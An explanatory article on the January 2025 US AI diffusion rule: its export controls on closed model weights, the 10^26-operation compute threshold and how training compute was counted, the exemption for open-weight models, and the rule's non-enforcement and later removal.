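# US export controls on AI model weights under the January 2025 AI diffusion rule

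## What the diffusion rule was and what it controlled

The AI diffusion rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was an export regulation that the US Commerce Department released on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which sets and enforces export controls on dual-use goods (civilian products that also have military uses), wrote the rule. It put the trained weights of the most advanced closed AI models under export control for the first time, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), and extended BIS's existing limits on AI chips to the whole world. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it removed the rule from the regulations.

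### Model weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and they contain what the model has learned. They start out close to random. The developer's computers run enormous amounts of text, code or images through the model, repeatedly comparing its output with the output the developer wanted and adjusting each number slightly to reduce the error. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), a law firm's alert to clients, defines weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's outputs for given inputs. Anyone who has the weights and the code that describes how the pieces of the model fit together can run the model on their own machines and train it further.

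Developers of closed-weight models keep these numbers private and usually sell access over the internet. The customer sends a question, the developer's servers return an answer, and the developer can log the exchange, refuse it or close the account. Someone with a copy of the weights escapes all of that. (Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and BIS left those models out of the control.)

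Copying a trained AI model costs almost nothing compared with training it. Training uses more computing power than any other stage of AI development, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), and can take thousands of specialized chips in one large data center. The trained model is what economists call a non-rivalrous good, because one person's use of it leaves just as much for others.

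Copying a model's weights takes far less time and hardware than training the model. Suppose training takes 10^26 arithmetic operations, the threshold at which the rule's control on weights began. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second continuously, would need about 116 days. Real chips run well below their top speed, so they would take longer. If the finished model has a trillion weights at two bytes each, the file is two terabytes. It fits on a single disk drive, and a connection of one gigabit a second can send it to another continent in about four and a half hours. Whoever copies it also avoids the failed experiments, data collection and payroll. They still need AI chips to run the model, though far fewer than it took to train.

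Sastry and colleagues conclude that restricting access to a trained model is much harder than keeping chips from particular buyers, because chips are physical objects from a supply chain that a handful of firms dominate. BIS also saw this difficulty. In its guidance to cloud companies, BIS (2025) warned that helping certain foreign customers to train a controlled model created "a substantial risk" of unlicensed export, because of the weights' "digital nature".

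### How a US export control works

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its authority extends to anything "subject to the EAR", and WilmerHale lists four ways for an item to qualify:

- it is of US origin;
- someone exports it from the United States;
- it is foreign-made but contains more than a minimal share of US content;
- it is foreign-made, but US technology or production equipment made it possible, in a sense that a "foreign direct product rule" spells out.

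The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote a new foreign direct product rule for model weights, so that a model trained abroad on US-controlled chips could also fall under US jurisdiction.

The regulations distinguish several ways an item can change hands. An *export* is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, including an upload to a server in Dublin. A *reexport* takes the item from one foreign country to another. In an *in-country transfer*, the item stays inside one foreign country but its end user or end use changes, as when one company in Singapore gives it to another. A *deemed export* is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. A foreign engineer who gains access to a controlled weight file in a San Francisco office can therefore trigger a license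 requirement even though the file never leaves the building. A *deemed reexport* is a similar release in a foreign country to a national of another country, such as a release in London to someone who is not British.

Once an item is subject to the EAR, an exporter works through four questions.

1. *How does BIS classify it?* The Commerce Control List gives each controlled item an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. BIS created ECCN 4E091 for the weights; the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Items that the list does not name mostly travel freely.
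2. *Does this transaction need a license?* The answer depends on the classification and the destination, and also on who will use the item and for what. For the controlled weights and the most advanced chips, BIS set the requirement worldwide.
3. *Does a license exception apply?* An exception is a standing permission, and the exporter who meets its conditions files no application. The conditions can be demanding. To receive chips under one of the new exceptions, BIS required a buyer to certify, among other things, that it would not rent them to outsiders for training controlled models.
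4. *If no exception applies, how will BIS judge the application?* The review policy gives the starting point. Under a presumption of approval the officials need a reason to refuse, and under a presumption of denial the applicant has to give them a reason to agree. Case-by-case review lies in between.

The diffusion rule required a license to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, but this was much less restrictive than a worldwide ban. A seller to a Japanese company in Tokyo could normally use a license exception, whereas an application to export to Shanghai faced a presumption of denial.

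All of these controls apply to transfers of items. A company that rents out computing power does not send its customer a chip, and for years BIS advised that such a service "would not be subject to the EAR" (guidance quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

### The chip controls that came first

BIS controlled hardware first. On 7 October 2022, it limited exports to China of advanced computing chips, chipmaking equipment, and items for supercomputers. A year later it issued tighter rules, which took effect on 17 November 2023. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) reports that the new rules kept the China-wide license requirement and that BIS presented them as a way to close loopholes. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives their purpose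 as keeping China from obtaining critical technologies to modernize its armed forces.

Chip controls are based on the idea that a country without the chips cannot train the best models. But a laboratory could train a model in the United States, on chips that no one could lawfully ship to Beijing, and then send the finished weights there, because no entry on the control list named them. The general prohibitions on dealing with blacklisted parties or assisting weapons programs still applied, but those depend on the recipient and the purpose, not on how capable the model is.

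Developers of closed models probably had little reason to do this, since their weights are their most valuable commercial secret. The more realistic cases were ordinary business, such as a US company copying its weights to a data center abroad to serve customers there, or a foreign developer training a model on rented US chips and taking the weights home.

### Chips, weights and data centers

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) divides the rule into three prongs. (WilmerHale counts two, because it files data centers under chips.)

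Chip controls were the largest part of the diffusion rule. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) describes the controls that BIS enforced before and after the rule as requiring licenses for advanced chips bound for roughly 40 countries, and for companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries wherever they operated. The diffusion rule replaced the list of countries with a license requirement for every destination. BIS then relaxed that requirement to different degrees, giving the United States and 18 allied destinations the easiest access, refusing nearly all exports to the embargoed group, and allowing limited quantities for everyone else.

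The rule's controls on model weights consisted of ECCN 4E091, its worldwide license requirement and the accompanying foreign direct product rule. BIS targeted the numerical weights themselves, and in WilmerHale's reading, a model's architecture and supporting code did not necessarily fall under the new classification. This scope is sensible because the weights are the expensive part of a model, and a competent team can often write the rest.

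For data centers, BIS built on a scheme from October 2024. A company that passes a government review becomes a "validated end user" and may receive controlled chips without a license for each shipment. The diffusion rule split the data center version of this status in two, one form for companies from the allied group that build around the world and another for companies that want approval in a single country. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a page of questions and answers, lists checks on ownership, cybersecurity, supply chains and staff among the duties that come with approval.

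The rule's parts make more sense together. If BIS had controlled only chips, finished models could still have gone abroad. A foreign developer could have gotten around a control on weights alone by buying the chips and training an equivalent model. A large data center in a third country holds the chips and, quite possibly, a copy of the weights, so a thief or a hostile government could get at either one there.

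### The risks that BIS cited

In the preamble to the rule, BIS relied on two government assessments. The February 2024 annual threat assessment from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was its source for four dangers. AI models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful offensive cyber operations, and assist in human rights violations such as mass surveillance, and they had potential for advanced military and intelligence use. An April 2024 Department of Homeland Security report on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats also found that AI may lower the barriers to such weapons for both states and other groups.

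BIS explained the weapons risk in the most detail. A model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could supply protocols and help troubleshoot them. People without the relevant training might then be able to design or produce a chemical or biological weapon at low cost.

These were forecasts about future models. BIS wrote of what models "will enable" as their capabilities improve and, as WilmerHale notes, did not believe that any existing model met the criteria for control. Acting early was not unreasonable, since a rule issued after the weights have left the country is too late. But the case for the rule rested on a judgment about where the technology was going, and a reader who doubted the trend had little reason to accept the rule's burdens.

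A control on weights also addresses some of the four dangers better than others. It works best against military and intelligence use by a rival state, which has the chips to run a stolen or purchased model and would rather not send its questions to an American company's servers. It works less well against a non-expert who wants help making a chemical weapon. He probably cannot run a frontier model at home, but he can use one over the internet, where the developer's safeguards stand in his way. A control on weights helps against him mainly by keeping the model away from hosts who would run it without safeguards.

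BIS wanted to keep US chips and models from adversaries, but also to spread them through recipients it had vetted. "Diffusion" in the rule's title refers to this spread. BIS said the benefits would include better access to healthcare, education and food, and help on climate change. On the day of release, then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule would keep the technology from adversaries while the United States continued to share its benefits with partners, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. BIS also cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, in which Congress tied national security to continued US leadership in technology. Critics later argued that the rule failed that standard.

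### From release to removal

BIS issued the diffusion rule as an interim final rule, a regulation that takes effect before the agency collects public comments. But BIS gave companies 120 days from publication before they had to comply.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | BIS releases the rule, effective the same day; the Federal Register publishes it on 15 January |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the rule and intends to rescind it |
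| 15 May 2025 | Compliance falls due for most of the rule |
| 15 January 2026 | Compliance falls due for the main security standards on stored weights and data centers |
| 19 November 2026 | The remote-access rule takes effect and formally removes the diffusion rule |

The grace period applied only to the rule's new requirements. According to BIS, some of the new license exceptions and authorizations were available as soon as the rule was published, so that companies able to move quickly could use them.

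On 13 May 2025, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported the rule as already rescinded, and many people described it that way, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. BIS then replaced it with a rule on a different subject, access by Chinese and other restricted companies to chips in foreign data centers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the rescission last among the new rule's four main provisions. The chip controls of 2022 and 2023 did not depend on the diffusion rule and remained in force throughout.

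## Which models the compute threshold covered

BIS defined the controlled models in ECCN 4E091 of the Commerce Control List, which covers "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" The words in single quotation marks have technical definitions, and whether a model is controlled usually depends on the definition of "operations."

BIS defined parameters as any values that a model learns during training. These include weights and biases, which are constants the model adds to its intermediate results. The threshold was the same whatever the model's purpose, whether it was a chatbot, an image generator or a model of protein structure.

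The entry did not cover a model's architecture, its training data or the code that trains and runs it, because these are not parameters. BIS also placed no new restriction on paid access over the internet, so a company in Brazil could still send questions to a model whose weights it was not permitted to hold. Published weights were exempt, as were the weights of closed models less powerful than the best published one.

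BIS left model architecture and code out of 4E091 because outsiders can often find them in public documents, or reverse engineer them more easily than they could train new weights. This reasoning is mostly right, but BIS also wrote in the same preamble that developers of closed models get more capability from the same computing power because of proprietary algorithmic advances. Those advances are in training code and engineers' knowledge, which 4E091 did not control.

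### How BIS counted operations

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or addition. BIS counted the operations in pre-training (the long first run on a large, general dataset) and in all later training, including fine-tuning on smaller, more specialized datasets. It did not count the work of collecting and curating the data.

In a technical note to the entry, BIS derived a formula from the example of a single layer that connects I inputs to O outputs and so has N = I × O weights.

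1. To pass one piece of data forward through the layer, the computer multiplies by each weight and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per weight, or 2N.
2. It then passes the error backward. It has to work out how to change each weight and also how much of the error to hand back to whatever came before, which takes twice as many operations, or 4N.
3. Each piece of data therefore costs 6N operations, and a dataset of D pieces costs 6ND.

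For a language model, a piece of data is a token, meaning a word or a fragment of one. If a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, the count is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25, which is 60 percent of the threshold. If the developer then uses another 5 × 10^25 operations for post-training, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold even though the file of weights is no bigger. A copy saved before post-training would still be below the threshold, and 4E091 would not apply to it.

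The formula only approximates the total BIS asked for, which was the number of operations in every step of training. It leaves out arithmetic that involves no weights, such as comparing tokens with each other. It can also overestimate the total if N includes every weight, because many large models use only a fraction of their weights for any given token. Since BIS counted operations and not parameters, N should presumably be the number of weights in use. A model with a trillion weights that uses 50 billion for each token would then count as a model of 50 billion.

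BIS counted all later training toward the threshold, which settled a question left open by Executive Order 14110. That order, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report on models above the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found it unclear whether fine-tuning counted toward the order's total. A developer could have stopped pre-training just below the threshold and made up the difference through fine-tuning. They proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15 percent of the original training compute, because at about that level it began to improve general performance measurably (by around 2 percent). BIS instead counted all fine-tuning, with no minimum.

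### Data that another model wrote

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have produced. A compute count that ignored the source of this text would be easy to evade. A developer could train one very large model, have it write examples on every subject, and train a smaller model on them, a technique called distillation. The smaller model would gain much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the count.

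Another BIS technical note covers models trained on data generated by other models. If more than ten percent of a model's training operations use unpublished data from a single other model, the developer must add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the generating model's weights are unpublished, the developer must also add all the operations used to train it.

Suppose a developer trains a small model with 4 × 10^25 operations, and a quarter of those operations use unpublished text generated by the developer's own larger closed model. Training the larger model took 7 × 10^25 operations, and generating the text took 10^24. The small model's official count is the sum of all three, 11.1 × 10^25, so BIS would control it. If only 8 percent of the small model's training operations had used that text, its count would have stayed at 4 × 10^25.

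Other provisions prevent overcounting and evasion. Different versions of one model count as a single model, so a developer could not keep each share under ten percent by splitting the data among near-identical copies. If several closed models supplied the data, only the one with the largest training run counts. No operation counts twice, even if the same earlier model helped train both of a model's teachers.

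The rule's note on counting training compute is thorough but too broad. If a closed model does more than a tenth of its training on unpublished output from a model above the threshold, its count includes all of that model's training compute, regardless of how much the training improved its abilities. On a plain reading, a modest model that a company distilled to run on phones would need the same license as the company's flagship model. BIS had good reason to stop developers from transferring a large model's abilities to a small, uncounted one, but the note includes no test of whether the abilities were transferred.

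### Which models have crossed the line

In January 2025, BIS said it knew of no open-weight model above 10^26 operations. It made no equally direct statement about closed models, though it described 10^26 as the scale of the "next generation". WilmerHale's reading that no existing model qualified fits the independent evidence. On 30 December 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos checked a list kept by Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates training compute, and found no known model above the threshold.

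Epoch AI had projected that the largest models would pass 10^26 operations during 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold each year. As far as outsiders could tell, the projection was a little early.

Epoch AI has since estimated that Claude Opus 4, a closed model from the US developer Anthropic, took 1.5 × 10^26 operations to train. It labels the estimate "Speculative" and gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, or from half the threshold to double it. Epoch AI based the estimate on an earlier, smaller Anthropic model that probably took 1 to 4 × 10^25 operations, reasoning that Opus 4 was almost certainly a larger undertaking. It suggests that the scale could be similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3. Its estimate for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which is equally speculative, is 5 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold.

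Some closed models have probably crossed the threshold, but an outsider cannot reliably list them. Newer models are no easier to classify. Poleg's *Frontier training compute*, a chart of Epoch AI data up to August 2026, shows the largest training runs still growing exponentially, though Poleg warns that estimates for recent and undisclosed runs may change.

The uncertainty mostly affects the public, since Anthropic knows how many operations it used to train Opus 4. BIS would have had to rely on the company's own count, at least at first, although chip purchases and electricity use limit how far a developer could understate it.

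### Why BIS chose compute

BIS wanted to control models capable enough to be dangerous, but it had no direct measure of that capability. It called training compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance, based on research into scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its number of parameters, the size of its dataset and the compute used to train it. Researchers disagreed about whether extra compute was better used for more parameters or more data. But according to BIS, they broadly agreed that more compute goes with better performance for a given architecture.

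Compute also has a practical advantage because companies set a compute budget before they start a large training run. They can tell months ahead whether the model will need a license, and arrange servers and security accordingly. Testers can't measure a model's dangerous abilities until the weights exist. Their results also depend on how hard they try, and a company that wants to avoid a license requirement has little incentive to try hard.

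A high threshold also spares small developers. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, paired the same 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million. Very few organizations can spend that much on one model, so university laboratories and start-ups did not have to consider 4E091 unless they were distilling from a model it covered.

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) criticizes the diffusion rule but explains well why compute appeals to regulators. Export agencies already write controls as numerical thresholds, enforce them by licensing shipments and check compliance by inspecting physical infrastructure. Compute fits this system, whereas a user's intentions and a model's deployment setting are hard to measure.

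BIS gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26. Models below that level were already on servers around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved nothing. Government experts also agreed that models at the new scale would "significantly reduce the barriers" to dangerous activities.

The argument from availability is more convincing. The experts may have been right, but BIS published no evidence that danger jumps at that point, and the scaling laws describe a fairly smooth relationship between compute and performance. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is unlikely to differ much from one trained with 1.1 × 10^26. Any threshold has this defect, and a round number that companies already knew from Executive Order 14110 was at least convenient.

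### Dangerous models below the line

Gupta and Reddie use "LLM Mirage" for the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the compute used to build it. They point out that the Ukrainian military uses models with only millions of parameters, roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. These models run on processors about 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, a high-end data center chip. They also cite Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin intended for training a model to identify radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers. Such systems can help to kill people and sink ships, but building them takes far fewer than 10^26 operations.

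These examples show that 4E091 was incomplete, but they are weaker evidence that BIS targeted the wrong models. A military that wants a small target-recognition model can train one on ordinary hardware, so requiring an export license for the weights would hardly slow it down. Controlling weights only makes sense when they are hard to reproduce, which in practice means controlling large models.

BIS's own account of the weapons risk strengthens the objection. Its main example was a model trained on chemical or biological data. Such a specialized model may need far less computation than a general chatbot, but BIS applied the same threshold to both, so the control could easily have failed to cover it.

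Small general-purpose models have also been improving quickly. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) collected benchmark scores for more than 5,000 open models from the website Hugging Face, using six tests of skills such as mathematics and following instructions. The model size needed to average 35 percent across the tests fell about tenfold in a year.

Puri, who works at the research institute RAND, then estimated the computing power needed for several kinds of attack, including disinformation campaigns, voice-cloning fraud and sexual extortion with fake images. He based each estimate on a real case and assumed models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. By his estimate, ten of Nvidia's older V100 chips would have been enough for any of the attacks, and he says anyone could buy all ten secondhand for a few thousand dollars. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens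 takes 2.7 × 10^24 operations, about 2.7% of the threshold.

Using Puri's findings against the threshold has two problems. He measured the size of models, which is only one of the two factors in the 6ND formula. Developers can make a small model better by training it on much more data, which raises training compute, so a tenfold fall in size need not mean a tenfold fall in compute. He also acknowledges that developers may tune models to do well on benchmarks without making them more useful, and that no one has fully established that models this small could carry out the attacks.

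Even if Puri is right about the attacks, BIS could not have dealt with them by lowering the threshold. He also estimated the computing power needed for legitimate work, such as predicting protein structures, transcribing calls and detecting spam, and every task needed more than the attacks did. A threshold low enough to restrict models capable of the attacks would therefore have restricted the models used for this work first. No compute threshold would work for harms of this kind, and BIS did not claim that one would. It wanted to address the rarer and more serious dangers it expected from the largest models.

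### Getting the same ability with fewer operations

A developer who wants to avoid the control or save money can look for ways to get the same performance from less training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated how much training several techniques could save. They were writing about Executive Order 14110 and the European Union's AI Act, so the last column of the table applies BIS's counting method to their list.

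| Technique | Estimated effect | Treatment under ECCN 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | About 2 percent better performance once it reaches 14.4 percent of the initial training compute | BIS counted all of it |
| Reusing a trained model to teach another | Up to about 10 times less training compute | The teacher's training counted if the teacher was closed and supplied unpublished data for more than ten percent of operations |
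| Enlarging a trained model and continuing | 20 to 76 percent less training compute | Both stages counted, but the saving did not |
| Spending more compute at run time | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more at run time | BIS did not count it |

Pistillo and Villalobos caution that these figures come from experiments that other researchers had designed for different purposes. Even as rough guides, they suggest that BIS had closed off much of the easy avoidance. Against a company that distills its own models, the ten percent provision is strict. (It is much less use against an outsider who harvests a model's answers without permission and reports nothing to BIS.)

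The threshold's largest gap is run-time compute, the computation a model uses to answer. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and it may try several approaches and check them. If the estimates are right, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26 on some tasks if its user ran it with hundreds of times more computation per answer. BIS counted the training that teaches a model to reason, but not run-time compute.

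BIS's chip controls partly addressed the use of extra compute to get better answers from a weaker model. Using hundreds of times more compute on every answer requires many more chips, which the diffusion rule also limited. Those limits work well against a country that wants a weaker model to do the work of a frontier model for thousands of analysts, but poorly against a small group with one important question, which can run a modest cluster for a week.

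General progress in training methods is even harder to deal with, because it weakens the threshold without anyone trying to evade it. BIS specified that compute tracks performance *given a fixed architecture*, but architectures and training methods keep changing. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance each year. A model that took 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train in 2025 could then be matched in 2026 by one that took 8 × 10^25, which a developer could send anywhere. Gupta and Reddie make a related point about hardware. They rate Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1 as state of the art, and note that Chinese firms trained both on chips that complied with US export limits.

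### A number that ages

The number of models over a fixed threshold also grows as companies spend more. At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed 10^25 operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and none were known to exceed 10^26. At fourfold growth a year, the compute used to train the largest models increases tenfold in about 20 months. Epoch AI, which considers compute a useful proxy for capability, concludes that regulators using such thresholds must either cope with many qualifying models or keep raising the threshold.

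Raising the compute threshold would exempt more models from the controls, and the models just below any given threshold become more capable as training methods improve. A regulator worried about capability would therefore lower the threshold, although raising it would reduce the regulator's workload. BIS's argument for 10^26 operations supports raising it, at least once comparable models are available everywhere, because BIS saw no point in controlling what adversaries could already get.

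Defenders of compute thresholds mostly concede that the measure is crude. Pistillo and Villalobos call it "simple and clean, albeit imprecise", and treat it as a way to pick out models that deserve a closer look. That defense suits the AI Act, under which a model above the threshold faces evaluations and reporting duties, better than it suits the diffusion rule. The diffusion rule's threshold triggered a license requirement, and BIS started from a presumption of denial for most of the world. An applicant could still argue its case, but the consequences of covering a model unnecessarily were far more serious than extra paperwork.

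Critics would rather measure what a model can do. Gupta and Reddie propose regularly updated tests of abilities relevant to weapons, covering data and algorithms as well as compute. Such tests would include a small but dangerous biological model and exclude a large but harmless one, but someone would have to build them and keep them secret and current. As a compromise, an early draft of California's bill would have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations *in 2024*, as judged by common benchmarks. This would have kept the standard of capability fixed as the number of operations needed to reach it fell, but every borderline model would have led to an argument over benchmarks.

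BIS left room to change its threshold. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that the controls would "initially" apply at 10^26 operations, and BIS said in the preamble that it would consider better measures of capability as they became available. BIS could act quickly because the Export Control Reform Act exempts rules of this kind from the usual requirement to propose a change and take comments first. It had also revised its chip thresholds a year after setting them. But BIS never applied 4E091, because it announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule before companies had to comply.

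## Why open-weight models were exempt

An open-weight model needed no license, even if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations. A US company that had trained a model with three times that amount would have needed a license to send the weights to a hospital group in Brazil, and its application would have faced a presumption of denial. But the company could have put the same file on a public website without asking BIS, and anyone in Brazil or in the Chinese army could then have downloaded it.

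BIS wrote three provisions into ECCN 4E091 that favored open models. It left published weights uncontrolled. It exempted closed models built from published weights, as long as the added training stayed under a limit. It also exempted closed models below a threshold that depended on the most capable published model.

### What counted as published

Under the EAR, unclassified technology or software is "published" once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", according to *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of the regulation. The EAR do not apply to published technology or software, so the exporter does not have to consider the destination or end user under them. SLAC's *Publicly Available*, a research laboratory's summary for its staff, lists ways to publish, including unlimited distribution at a conference open to the interested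 public and posting on a public internet site. Developers of open-weight models normally post the weights on such a site.

The condition about further dissemination excludes some models that people loosely call open. A developer who gives weights only to researchers who promise not to share them has not published them. It is less clear whether a model counts as published if anyone can download it but the license forbids redistribution. A law firm wrote in a January 2025 summary on Mondaq that "many" open-weight models would fall outside the control, depending on their license terms. Models under the MIT license clearly meet the condition because the license lets anyone copy and redistribute them.

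BIS also protected publication in its security guidelines for data centers that hold controlled weights. The guidelines ended with an "Exemption for Intentional Publication", under which nothing in them prevented a company from deliberately publishing weights, data or code. A company that had promised to keep a model on dedicated, closely monitored machines could therefore still decide to publish its weights later.

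### Closed models built on open ones

Many companies train an open model further on their own data and keep the result private. The operations count included earlier training by others, so without an exemption, any company with a private, lightly customized copy of an open model above the threshold would have held a controlled item. BIS wanted to avoid this because users of open models may need to fine-tune them for beneficial purposes.

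BIS set the limit on added training at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a second quantity, whichever is higher, in the Commerce Control List entry, which is the binding text. The preamble to the same rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, and a law firm's summary on Mondaq gives the limit as 10^25 operations or 10 percent.

The rule is less clear about what the 25 percent is a percentage of. BIS wrote "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", but 4E091 has two notes numbered 2. Technical Note 2 explains how to count a model's training operations, which would make the limit a quarter of the model's own total. The ordinary Note 2 sets the floor tied to the best open model, so under that reading the limit would be a quarter of the floor.

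The choice between these readings could determine whether a company needs a license. Suppose a developer has published a wastefully trained model that took 4 × 10^26 operations, the floor stands at 2 × 10^26, and a company adds 8 × 10^25 operations. The company needs no license if the limit is a quarter of the new model's total, or 1.2 × 10^26, but it does need one if the limit is a quarter of the floor, or 5 × 10^25. The floor seems the likelier meaning, since 2.5 × 10^25 is exactly a quarter of the 10^26 threshold and BIS may have wanted to keep the same proportion as the floor rose. But the text supports either reading, and a careful company would have asked BIS.

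In January 2025 this provision applied to almost no models, and BIS was preparing for the next generation. A model that reaches 10^26 operations with at most 2.5 × 10^25 of added training must start from an open model trained with at least 7.5 × 10^25, and BIS knew of no open model above 10^26.

The rule also favored open models as teachers for distillation. It added the operations used to train a teacher to the student's total only if the teacher's weights were unpublished. If a company used 4 × 10^25 operations to train a small model on unpublished text from a closed model of 9 × 10^25, the small model would be controlled because its total would exceed 1.3 × 10^26. With an open teacher of the same size, the total would stay just above 4 × 10^25. This gave US companies a regulatory reason to distill from an open model, possibly a Chinese one, rather than from their own closed flagship models.

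### The floor tied to the best open model

The third provision was meant to relieve developers of closed models. BIS reasoned that once anyone can download a powerful model for free, nobody has an incentive to divert the weights of a weaker closed one. It therefore promised in the preamble not to require a license for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model".

BIS wrote this promise into the control list as a limit on training operations. It did not control a model trained with fewer operations than the number "needed" to train one as capable as the most advanced published model, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. The limit depends heavily on how "needed" is interpreted, because developers need different amounts of computation for the same result.

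One company might train a closed model using 3 × 10^26 operations, while another publishes an open model that scores slightly higher and took only 8 × 10^25.

| Meaning of "needed" | Where the floor lands | The closed model |
|---|---|---|
| What the closed developer would need with its own methods | Slightly above 3 × 10^26 | Exempt |
| What the open model actually used | 8 × 10^25, below the ordinary threshold | Controlled |
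| What the most efficient published methods would need | At most 8 × 10^25 if the open developer disclosed its methods, possibly higher if not | Probably controlled |

The preamble leaves all three possibilities open, but in the control list BIS added that the number is "based on the most efficient 'published' methods", which settles most of the question. The closed developer's own inefficiency therefore does not help it. The open model's actual count does not determine the number either, because a company can publish a model's weights without publishing how it trained them. If the best public recipe would take 2 × 10^26 operations to match the open model, the floor is 2 × 10^26, and our closed model, at 3 × 10^26, still needs a license.

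This result contradicts the purpose BIS gave. The closed model is weaker than one anybody can download, so by BIS's own reasoning no one would bother to divert it, but it stays controlled because its developer trained it inefficiently. The opposite error is also possible. With the floor at 2 × 10^26 operations, a company with excellent secret methods could use 1.5 × 10^26 to train a model better than any open one and send the weights abroad freely. This is realistic, since BIS believed that closed developers were getting more capability from the same computation.

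BIS added that the number of operations needed "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements", to give companies certainty. If researchers later found a way to match the open model with half the computation, the floor would stay at 2 × 10^26, and a model that a company had already exported under it would not become controlled. But the company could use the same discovery to train a much stronger model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which would also be exempt. A floor that never falls therefore exempts more capable closed models every year, even if no one publishes a better open one.

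A company's own benchmark results were not enough to show that its model was exempt. To classify the model itself, the company had to rely on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. If none existed, it had to submit a classification request. Officials would have had to choose the benchmarks, identify the best published model and estimate what the best public methods would need to match it. General benchmarks are also a poor measure of the dangers that worried BIS, since two models can have the same average score when only one is good at troubleshooting a biology experiment.

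### BIS's reasons

BIS gave mostly practical reasons for exempting open-weight models, and it explicitly limited those reasons to conditions at the time. Officials judged that the economic and social benefits outweighed the risks "for now", and that open models were "currently" weaker than the best closed ones.

The benefits of open-weight models came from how many people could use them. Small research groups could study whether models are safe and trustworthy, and work on defenses against threats such as cyberattacks. Small companies could build products that the big developers lacked the expertise to make, and BIS gave translation apps as an example. Governments and independent researchers could examine a model's risks. BIS wrote that only the developer, those who negotiate with it, and those who steal the weights can take full advantage of a closed model.

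BIS also described the exemption as "consistent with its general practice", meaning the EAR's treatment of published information. That practice explains why an exemption was the default, but BIS had a precedent for departing from it. The definition of "published" begins with exceptions. In its entry on encryption software, which it reprinted in the diffusion rule, BIS explained that it controls such software for what it can do, not for any information it conveys, and therefore treats it differently from other software. The same argument would apply at least as well to model weights, since people don't read them for information.

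### The 2024 NTIA report

BIS cited one outside study of the question, by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which like BIS is part of the Commerce Department. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (NTIA 2024), released on 30 July 2024, is a report on whether the government should restrict open models. ("Dual-use foundation models" are large general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks.) In the chapter "Policy Approaches and Recommendations", NTIA considered restricting the weights, accepting or promoting openness, and monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and it chose the last of these.

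The decision depended on marginal risk, the danger that open weights add beyond what people could already do without them. NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions in 2024, but also too little evidence to rule out future restrictions. A ban would have made that evidence harder to collect, because researchers and regulators learn about the technology partly by studying open models.

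Under NTIA's monitoring plan, the government would choose early-warning indicators for each danger, set a threshold for each indicator and prepare possible responses before any indicator crossed its threshold. Closed models would provide the main warning, because their current capabilities are a good guide to what open models will be able to do later. NTIA called the time open models take to catch up the "policymaking runway". It admitted that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

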